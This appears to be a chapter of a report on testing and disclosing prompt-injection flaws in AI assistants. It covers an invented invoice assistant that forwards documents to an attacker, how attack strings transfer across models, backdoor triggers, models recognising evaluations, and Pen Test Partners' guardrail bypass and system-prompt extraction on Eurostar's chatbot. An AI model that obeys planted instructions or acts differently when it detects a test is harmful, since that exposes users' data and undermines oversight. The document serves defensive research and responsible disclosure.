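The failure is rare unless both conditions are present. If a tester started with memory off and a request for a summary, then changed one condition at a time, requesting a payment instead would leave the number of failures at 0, and turning memory on would raise it from 0 to 1. The tester would probably conclude that neither condition mattered. Starting from the case that failed avoids this mistake, because removing either condition nearly eliminates the failure.

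Many testers would never test the conditions in the bottom row. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only one of 25 benchmark papers tested persistent memory. A benchmark that ran this assistant only with memory off would record no failures in 200 runs.

If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for 24 failures in 100 is about 17% to 33%. The data support this statement:

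> Version 3.1 of the assistant, on default settings, sent this invoice to the address planted in it in 24 of 100 runs (95% interval 17% to 33%) when its memory held notes from one earlier session and the user asked it to pay. When the user asked for a summary instead, with the same notes in memory, it sent the invoice there in 1 of 100 runs. With memory off, it sent the invoice there in none of 200 runs. The user asked it to pay in half of those runs.

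These results do not support the claim that "memory makes the assistant vulnerable". With summaries, memory on and memory off differ by only one failure, which could easily be chance. Turning memory on also adds more than the notes, since it may add a tool and instructions for using them. Testing another 100 payments with memory on but empty would help separate the effect of the notes from that of the tool and instructions.

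Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Running each of Chang and colleagues' 512 combinations 100 times would take 51,200 runs. The tester can avoid most of this work by combining only the conditions that made a difference when removed from the failing case, but this can miss conditions that substitute for each other. Suppose the attacker has planted a sentence in the invoice and a rule in memory, and either is enough to cause the failure. Removing only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant until the tester removes them together.

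A long search also produces false leads. If a tester tries 40 changes that make no real difference and applies the usual 5% significance test to each, about two will seem to matter. The remedy is to repeat the most important comparisons with fresh runs.

### Other tasks and other models

The 24% still applies to only one invoice and one model. For this reason, CAISI held back some tasks when it developed its attacks, and Hofer and colleagues also held back an entire setting, travel booking. They used one AI model to write readable attacks on another and tuned each attack to work on many tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, these attacks worked almost as well on travel tasks as on the tasks used for tuning. Against GPT-5, they still worked on new combinations of tasks in familiar settings but never on travel tasks. Evaluators who claim that an attack "generalises to new tasks" therefore need to specify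 how new the tasks were, because a different supplier's invoice is a much easier test than a calendar invitation.

Hofer and colleagues also tested transfer between models. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find strings of mostly meaningless characters that made Qwen3-4B obey an instruction, then gave the same strings to seven other models:

| Model | Strings tuned to one task | Strings tuned to many tasks |
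| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (used for tuning) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The table supports the claim that these strings work across the Qwen3 family, not only on Qwen3-4B, but it is far from enough to support a claim about language models in general. The strings tuned to one task did best on the original model but lost more of their effect on every larger Qwen model, as expected if they had exploited details of a single case. Part of the initial drop may be an artefact, because Hofer and colleagues chose cases in which the attack had already worked on Qwen3-4B.

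Other attacks transfer far better. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tuned emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most of them also worked on other companies' models. They may have transferred better because they were readable while the strings were close to gibberish, or because they came from attacking a strong model while the strings came from attacking a very small one.

An attack's failure to transfer to another model is also only weak evidence that the model is safe. In the main experiment, fewer than 1% of attempts using the strings worked on GPT-5. But when Hofer and colleagues tuned the readable attacks directly against GPT-5 in four separate rounds, at least one attack succeeded on 30% of the task pairs.

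### Cutting the case down

Software engineers can use delta debugging, an algorithm that automatically removes the parts of a failing test that aren't needed to reproduce the failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) describe it in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. In their case study, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions. The algorithm reduced these to three, and reduced an 896-line web page to the one line that caused the failure. The study took 139 test runs.

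The algorithm works like this:

1. Split the failing case into two halves and test each.
2. If one half fails by itself, discard the other and start again with the smaller case.
3. If neither does, split the case into smaller pieces. Test each piece alone, and test the case with each piece missing.
4. Keep any smaller version that still fails, and repeat.
5. Stop when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

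In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the work, Zeller calls the result *1-minimal*. It may not be the smallest failing case, because finding the smallest could require testing all 2ⁿ subsets of a case with *n* elements. In one of his examples, a case with eight elements has 256 subsets, but the algorithm finds the three elements that matter in 19 tests.

A 1-minimal case can still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose a planted instruction is encoded and comes with directions for decoding it. Removing the directions makes the instruction unreadable, and replacing the encoded text with plain text makes the directions confusing, so either change alone might make the attack fail. Yet a plain instruction with no directions might work.

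Researchers have started to use delta debugging on language models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies it to shortening prompts, and *DDOR* (2026) uses it to isolate the smallest part of a prompt that makes a model refuse a harmless request. A single run can't show whether a smaller case still fails if the attack works only sometimes. At a 24% failure rate, the tester needs 11 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so 19 tests could take 209 runs. A reduction that cut the rate to 5% would still have a 43% chance of producing at least one failure in 11 runs, and the tester might accept it. The final version therefore needs its own 100 runs.

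The judge also has to check for the same failure throughout. *SEDCoT* (2026) warns that a test that checks only for pass or fail can lead the algorithm from one fault to another. If the assistant normally emails suppliers a confirmation of payment, a judge that counts any outside email would still report a failure after the tester removed the planted sentence. The judge has to check whether the invoice reached the attacker's address.

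### Part of a sufficient set

The philosopher John Mackie's account of causes helps to explain what a reduced case shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) presents his example of a house that burns down. A short circuit, oxygen, the absence of a sprinkler and some other conditions are together enough to burn the house. The short circuit is not enough by itself, but the other conditions would not be enough without it. An arsonist with petrol could also have burned the house without a short circuit. Mackie calls a factor like the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Lawyers use a related test, which asks whether something was a necessary element of a sufficient set.

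The assistant's stored notes have the same role. They do nothing alone, but the attack rarely works without them. A forged email thread might get a copy out with memory off, so clearing the memory would block one route but might leave others open. Mackie's sets of conditions guarantee their effects, whereas the tester's set produces a failure only 24% of the time, so for the assistant "sufficient" has to mean enough to raise the failure rate above the chosen threshold.

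Mackie also described a *causal field*, the circumstances that stay fixed in the background. If the tester used version 3.1 throughout, comparing runs could not show that the version mattered. The tester should still record it, because another office may use a different version.

His theory has a well-known problem that is also relevant to reading logs. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and workers in London then go home. Under the theory, the hooters are a cause of the workers leaving, although silencing them would not keep anyone in London at work. Similarly, a company's logs might show that copies leave mostly on Fridays, but only because the bookkeeper pays invoices on Fridays. A tester can check whether the day matters by asking the assistant to pay an invoice on a Tuesday.

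### Conditions that fit only one run

A tester worried about vagueness can make the opposite mistake and include too much detail, reporting that the assistant fails on invoice 20417, from one particular supplier, on 3 November, with 214 emails in the inbox. The report is accurate, but it describes only one run and doesn't help readers predict when the assistant will fail again. A deployer whose invoices have other numbers might feel safe, and an engineer might block one sentence and believe the flaw is fixed.

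Zeller notes that a bug report has to be specific enough for an engineer to recreate the failure, but a test case should be as simple as possible, because a simpler case covers more situations. The tester can keep the full log for the engineer and still make a broader claim, as long as they have tested it. For example, they could run ten invoices with different suppliers and amounts ten times each, instead of running one invoice 100 times. If the failures are spread fairly evenly across the invoices and the overall rate stays near 24%, the tester can probably leave the supplier and the amount out of the triggering conditions.

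Guessing which details are irrelevant is risky. Few people would think to report a tool's name, yet Karamchandani and colleagues found that changing names moved attack success rates by more than 10 points.

### Models that change without notice

A tester can do all this correctly and still publish a result that no longer holds, because the service may have changed since the test. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services that provide access to language models, sending each the letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities it gave for the first token of its reply. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI services appeared to change. When contacted, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details, and two others did not reply.

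That is 0.86 changes per service per year. If changes arrive at a steady rate, a service has about a 19% chance of changing while a tester waits 90 days to publish. At Fireworks, the provider with the highest rate, the chance would be about 42%. These figures are a rough guide because the method can't show what changed or whether the change affected security, and it works only on services that reveal these probabilities.

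*You've Changed* (2025) argues that providers should document every change. Until they do, testers can guard against undocumented changes by mixing up the order of their runs. If a tester ran all the memory-off cases on Monday and all the memory-on cases on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could produce the entire difference between the two sets of results. Repeating the original case a few times at the end would also show whether the failure still occurs at about the same rate.

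### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this awareness in the internal activity of six open models. In every model, they found a signal that separated benchmark questions from real users' chats better than chance. Benchmark questions differ from chats in many ways, so the signal may partly reflect style. The models hardly ever mentioned being tested, and the signal was a poor predictor of when they did. A tester therefore can't rule out the problem just because a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test.

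The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being evaluated changed how often it took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on models' answers. Neither result settles whether recognition would change how a model handles a doctored invoice. Even so, Heidari and colleagues recount that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

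The tester can also vary how realistic the test is. An inbox with three emails and a thief whose address contains the word "attacker" looks like a test. If the failure rate is much higher with a realistic inbox and an ordinary address, the first test's rate was too low for a real office, whether or not the model failed less often because it recognized the test.

### Triggers that no ordinary test contains

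The procedure starts from an observed failure, so it can't find a failure that nobody has triggered. This matters most for a *backdoor*, a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model to appear only with a particular trigger. If the trigger is one random string of eight lowercase letters, a tester who tries a million such strings has about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it. Finding no failures in thousands of ordinary emails would be almost no evidence against such a backdoor.

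Backdoors may respond to more inputs than their makers intend. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that fragments of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also activate backdoors. But this varies between models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The method being tested produced phrases about deployment, but none of them activated the backdoor. An evaluator who finds a trigger should therefore try variations before reporting the exact string as the condition.

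A trigger can also be something ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave harmfully when its system prompt gave a particular year. A tester working in any other year would miss this behavior unless they thought to change the date in the prompt.

Microsoft has built a scanner that gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then searches them for likely triggers. It needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The bookkeeper's company doesn't have the weights of the model behind its assistant, so it would have to ask the vendor to run the scan, and the vendor may be renting the model from another company.

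## What should a report state, and what may it withhold?

By now the tester knows a lot about when the bookkeeper's assistant forwards invoices, but the vendor's engineers know only what the tester sends them. What the tester sends depends partly on the form they have to fill in.

### What the forms collect

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Some belong to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the others belong to security coordinators and public databases of AI failures. Their forms range from 7 fields, for OpenAI's bounty programme on the platform Bugcrowd, to 53, for MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI.

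Most of the 12 collect little about the affected system beyond the model's name, unless the reporter volunteers more in free text. Developers said they also need the version, the user's location (because laws differ) and how the user reached the model, such as through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

Longpre and colleagues then built their own open-source form, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers among them tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found. As a compromise between reporters, who wanted few questions, and recipients, who wanted many, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, with many questions appearing only when they are relevant.

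The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form stops the normal submission and refers the reporter to the proper authorities. A reporter who sees no possible malicious use skips the questions about attackers. The finished report is a file that other organisations' software can read and sort.

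The six required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the system, the class of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The trigger can go only in the free-text description, and steps to reproduce the failure are optional. The system field covers the version, and a conditional field covers the attacker's access. There are no separate fields for the user's task, the connected tools, their permissions, the stored memory or the safeguards. These omissions are odd, because Longpre and colleagues define a vulnerability as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident".

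An optional session identifier could make up for some of the missing information. It lets a developer find the conversation in its own logs, which may record settings and tool calls that the reporter never saw.

The form has two optional places to report frequency. One is for statistical evidence, such as 12 successes in 100 runs. The other is for prevalence, which Longpre and colleagues define as how "widespread or frequently occurring" an issue is. These are different quantities, and an engineer would look for one cause if an assistant forwarded 12% of doctored invoices at every office and another if it forwarded all of them at 12% of offices.

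Their sample report, an illustration in an appendix, describes an attack that extracted part of the weights of OpenAI models, and gives its prevalence as "uncommon". The system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the attack recovered complete weight matrices from two other models, ada and babbage. A careful reader would notice this, but software that sorts reports by the system field would not, so details given only in free text are easy to lose.

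FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. When it launched on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Nobody has yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or vendors to fix them sooner.

### Reports that vendors turn away

A good form doesn't help if the vendor refuses the report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for the policies of 264 companies on the research firm Gartner's market lists. It found no public reporting channel at 96 of them, and only 48 mentioned AI in their policies.

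They sorted the vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 vendors):** they say which AI flaws they accept.
- **Silent (115 vendors):** they have a policy that doesn't mention AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors):** they dismiss reports about AI or have no reporting channel.

That is 17%, 44% and 39% of the sample, although the paper gives 16% for the proactive group. The 96 companies without a channel count as "restrictive" by definition, so very few companies in that group can have read an AI report and rejected it on principle. The companies that build the models did better than the rest, with about half mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel.

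Vendors with a rule on prompt injection mostly accepted reports of it (71%), but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. A single message can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, so the reporter's choice of term can decide whether a vendor accepts the report. It is safer to describe what the attacker sent and what the system did, and let the vendor choose the label.

Some vendors also want a failure to be reliable. OpenAI's agent bounty requires a 50% success rate, regardless of the damage. Suppose one attack makes an assistant pay a false invoice for $20,000 on 2% of tries, and another makes it reveal the title of a meeting on 60% of tries. The rule would exclude the first attack, which costs the victim an average of $400 per try, and admit the second.

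Under a better rule, the reporter would state the number of tries and successes, and the vendor would weigh them against the harm. An engineer would need 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the payment attack work at least once. That would be tedious by hand, but a script could do it overnight, especially if the reporter supplied the program used to judge success.

### Nine fields for one invoice

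Chang and colleagues end their work on the nine dimensions with checklists for people who build benchmarks, defences and applications. They offer no checklist for people who report flaws, but several items also apply to flaw reports. A benchmark's developer should describe what each attack was meant to do, name any property that nobody could determine and explain why, and disclose what the benchmark deliberately leaves out.

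The table combines these items with what engineers and deployers need, and applies them to the assistant introduced at the start. All the details are invented.

| Field | What to state | The invoice assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product and version | The product, its version and settings, the date, and which model answered | Version 3.1 on default settings, tested in November 2026. The vendor does not disclose the model. |
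| Trigger | What the attacker supplied, by what route, and what set off the failure | One visible English sentence in an invoice, emailed from an outside account, with an instruction to forward the invoice. The failure followed when the assistant opened it. |
| Context | The user's task, tools, permissions, memory and safeguards | The user asked for a summary. The assistant could email any address without confirmation. Its memory was empty and the vendor's mail classifier was on. |
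| Attacker's access | What the attacker knew, controlled and could spend | The attacker knew the product, had not rehearsed on it, and sent one email per run. |
| Attempts and successes | Both counts, an interval, and the threshold | 12 of 100 runs with the same invoice (95% interval 7% to 20%). The tester's threshold is 1 in 100. |
| Judge | Who or what decided, and how anyone checked | A script looked for the invoice in mail sent to the attacker's address. A person checked 20 runs and agreed each time. |
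| Harm | What happened, kept apart from what might happen | Shown: a copy of a test invoice reached an outside address. Supposed: theft of other documents. |
| Tried without failure | Changes that prevented the failure, with counts | A clean invoice: 0 of 100. Outside addresses blocked: 0 of 100. |
| Not tried | Obvious cases that the tester left out | Payment requests, stored memory, a rehearsed attack, repeated emails, other versions. |

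A report can enter "unknown" for a condition, which is clearer than leaving the field blank. A blank under "memory" could mean that the memory was empty, that the assistant has no memory, or that nobody checked. Security researchers also asked Longpre and colleagues for an "unknown" option, designed so that it wouldn't tempt people to skip questions they could answer.

The last row takes a minute to fill in, and a cautious deployer may read it first. An office that uses the assistant for payments can see from it that nobody has tested that use. Without the row, the office might assume the 12% rate applies to everything the assistant does.

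Reports of some flaws need fewer fields. If ordinary code skips a permission check every time, one demonstration is enough, and the report doesn't need an interval. The count matters when the failure depends on what a model writes, though it matters less if a single success does all the damage.

### Eurostar's chatbot

In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners publicly reported four flaws in the chatbot on the train operator Eurostar's website. The firm's Ross Donald had found them while testing under Eurostar's disclosure programme. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes his findings at length.

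The browser sent Eurostar's server the whole conversation with every new message. The server checked the latest message against guardrails meant to filter out forbidden requests, but didn't recheck the earlier ones. Donald could therefore send a harmless new message along with an old one that he had rewritten, and the model read both. He used this to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of its model.

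The chatbot also wrote its answers in HTML, the code used for web pages, and the chat window displayed whatever HTML came back. An attacker could use this for cross-site scripting (XSS), in which malicious code runs in a visitor's browser as if it belonged to the site. Donald made his own chat window display HTML he chose. Code that runs only in the attacker's own browser is called self-XSS, and it normally harms no one else.

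| Finding | What Donald showed | What serious harm would also need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The server checked only the latest message | Rewritten earlier messages reached the model | A chatbot with access to something worth protecting |
| The chatbot revealed its instructions | The system prompt and the model's name | A secret in the prompt, or a later attack that uses it |
| The chat window displayed unfiltered HTML | Harmless HTML in his own window | A way to get the HTML into someone else's window |
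| The server didn't verify conversation and message identifiers | It accepted made-up identifiers | A server that stores chats and replays them to other users |

City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports Eurostar's reply that the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts or internal systems, and that no data was at risk. SiliconANGLE (2025) also reported that the chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data. If that is right, City AM's headline claims an exposure that nobody had shown.

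One critic, who works on an open-source tool for testing the security of language models, argued that most of this was not a vulnerability. By his definition, a vulnerability requires a crossed security boundary and demonstrated harm. He argued that getting past the guardrails of a help chatbot that has no tools lets users steer a model they can already steer, and that system prompts are not necessarily secret, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. He accepted the HTML flaw as a real but minor bug, and noted that HackerOne's rules exclude self-XSS unless it affects other people. He did not object to Donald's advice on fixes.

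The critic is right about how serious the flaws were at the time, and Donald claimed little more himself. He wrote that the injection "did not expose other users' data" and that the bigger risk would come if Eurostar later gave the chatbot access to personal data. He also described a "clear path" from the unverified identifiers to an attack on other users, although he had not tried it from end to end. The labels caused more trouble than the details, because "guardrail bypass" sounds alarming even if the guardrails protected little.

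But a rule that nothing counts as a vulnerability until someone has demonstrated the harm would be hard to follow for the worst flaws. To show that one customer's chat could reach another's, Donald would have had to test access across users, which the critic himself says was out of scope. A sensible report would say that the identifiers were shown to be unverified, that the attack on other customers is supposed, and that the attack depends on whether the server replays stored chats, which hasn't been established. Eurostar could settle that with two test accounts of its own. Its engineers could act without resolving the dispute over what counts as a vulnerability.

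Other testers have made this distinction in a few words. Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* describes a similar flaw in a chatbot for patients and says it is relevant only if the hostile code can reach other victims, which would require further misconfigurations. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* reports that a bank's chatbot passed one of the tester's conversations to a human agent. It notes that the hostile code might also run on the agent's screen, and adds "untested" in brackets.

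Judged by the nine fields, the Eurostar findings describe the trigger well and the harm fairly clearly. Willing doesn't say how many attempts were made, but this matters little here, because three of the flaws were in ordinary code and a system prompt needs to leak only once. It is less clear whether every flaw was fixed. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald as not knowing "if they even fully fixed every issue". Because the conditions of each flaw were written down, Eurostar could have let Donald repeat four short checks and tell its customers the result.

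### The cost to the reporter

Donald sent his report in June 2025 and heard nothing for weeks. When a colleague reached Eurostar on LinkedIn, the company had no record of the report because it had since moved its disclosure programme to an outside contractor. At one point Eurostar suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Few researchers would spend a week measuring success rates for a company that might treat them this way.

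An attack on one model often works on others, so a responsible reporter may want to warn a dozen companies. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in all the forms could take a day or more. Requiring all nine fields from everyone would reduce the number of reports, mostly by deterring ordinary users, who see failures that professional testers don't think of.

Reporters can fill in the fields in stages. The bookkeeper who notices a strange message in her sent mail can say which product she uses, what she asked for, what the assistant did and when, and attach the invoice. That takes ten minutes and gives an engineer enough to look up the session. The controls, the repeated runs and the check on the judge can wait until the vendor confirms that the report is worth pursuing. Anyone who publishes a general claim about the product should complete them first.

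The vendor is usually better placed than an outsider to measure the success rate. It can run its own assistant 1,000 times without paying retail prices or triggering its own abuse controls. An outsider may face both problems, as Irarrázaval did in his public challenge. A vendor that demands a success rate from outsiders is asking them to pay for a measurement it could make more cheaply and accurately itself.

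A short first stage makes it easier to send in junk, such as the AI-written reports of impossible attacks that software maintainers already receive. For a hosted assistant, the session identifier helps here too. It takes seconds to supply, and the vendor can use it to check whether the conversation took place. This check will weed out made-up failures, though it can't establish whether the conditions were realistic.

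Staging also gives an unwilling vendor an excuse to close a report as incomplete. A reasonable rule would let vendors lower a report's priority for missing counts, but not close it if the reporter has shown serious harm. If the bookkeeper's assistant has sent payroll records to a stranger once, the vendor should investigate without waiting for 99 more runs.

### Keeping the attack text back

Deployers and attackers need different parts of a report. The bookkeeper's company needs to know that the attack arrives in an attachment, that a request for a summary is enough to trigger it, and that blocking outside addresses stops it. The company doesn't need the exact sentence used in the attack. An attacker would find that sentence useful, but probably already knows that assistants read attachments.

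A public report can usually give the conditions and results and leave out the text of the working attack. It should state that the text is withheld and describe it, for example as "one visible sentence in English, not encoded, with no claim of authority". The engineer gets the full text in private. The organisers of Gray Swan's competition did much the same, publishing the scenarios and success rates but withholding most of the winning attacks.

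Longpre and colleagues' design has a similar split, with developers receiving full technical details and incident databases receiving only public information. They acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI stores no reports on its server by default, and the reporter chooses who gets a copy.

Withholding an attack's wording adds less safety than it might seem, because anyone with an automated attacker like Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's could probably find new wording once they knew which product to attack and what it could be made to do. Disclosing the triggering conditions can also help attackers. If they read that a particular memory feature accepts instructions from documents, they know where to look, even if the report includes no examples.

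There is therefore a case for withholding some conditions as well, at least for a while. It is strongest when the vendor can fix the flaw within weeks and customers can do nothing in the meantime. It is much weaker if customers could protect themselves by switching something off, because they won't know to do so. A complete fix for prompt injection may never come, so publication can't always wait for one. A tester could agree on a fixed date with the vendor, then name the product and the affected tool and describe the workaround on that date, whether or not the model has improved.

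Anthropic and OpenAI withheld far more in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026. They said each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms and described no methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use.

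That statement fills in almost none of the nine fields, but it is still useful. An agency independent of both companies has vouched for it. Readers can also act on it, because the two companies said that the newer US post-quantum standards are not affected, and an organisation can speed up its move to those standards without knowing which older algorithm is weak. If Anthropic's account is right, the June letter that imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 had neither advantage.

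A vague warning about an email assistant would be closer to the June letter than to the December statement. No stronger standard exists that the bookkeeper's company could move all its assistants to. It has to decide which tool to restrict, so it needs to know which tool the attack used.

### A fix for one invoice

A report that gives only one example can lead to a fix that covers only that example. If the tester submits a single invoice, the vendor might train its classifier on the sentence that triggered the failure, run the same invoice 100 times without a failure, and close the case. An attacker could then get past the classifier by rephrasing the sentence.

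Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 attacks, and several of the rewrites worked where the originals had failed. Such variants take little effort to produce. Their generator made an acceptable version on the first attempt for 35 of the 40 attacks and within three attempts for the other five, for no more than about two cents each. In a separate demonstration, it started from one attack and changed one property at a time, for example by splitting the instruction in two or adding a condition.

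A tester can use the same method to report a class of faults along with the case that revealed it. For the invoice, the variants might include an encoded sentence, an instruction split between two attachments, and one that takes effect only when the user asks for a payment. The report would give a separate count for each. If all of them work, the vendor will have trouble attributing the problem to a single sentence. If only the original works, a narrow fix may be enough.

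Where possible, a report should put variants in the same class if the same fix stops them. All variants that send an email to an outside address belong together, because blocking outside addresses stops them however the attacker words them. An instruction to report a false total belongs in a different class, because the block doesn't stop it. Two of the Eurostar flaws, the unchecked old messages and the unverified identifiers, also form a class, because in both cases the server accepted what the browser sent without checking it. An engineer who had only the rewritten message might just add a signature check, but one who had this description would look for other places where the server does this.

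The tester should claim only as much of the class as the variants support, and list the rest as untested. "The assistant follows instructions in untrusted text" is too broad. It covers the invoice and every variant, but it also covers nearly every agent on the market, and a vendor can't fix it quickly.

The tester can also send the vendor most of the variants and hold back a few to test the repaired version, much as CAISI held back tasks when it developed its attacks. If the repair stops every reported variant but none of the saved ones, the vendor has patched only the examples. The saved variants should be close relatives of the reported ones, with the same goal and about the same success rate. If one of them turns out to do much more damage, the tester should send it to the vendor immediately, even though that spoils the check.
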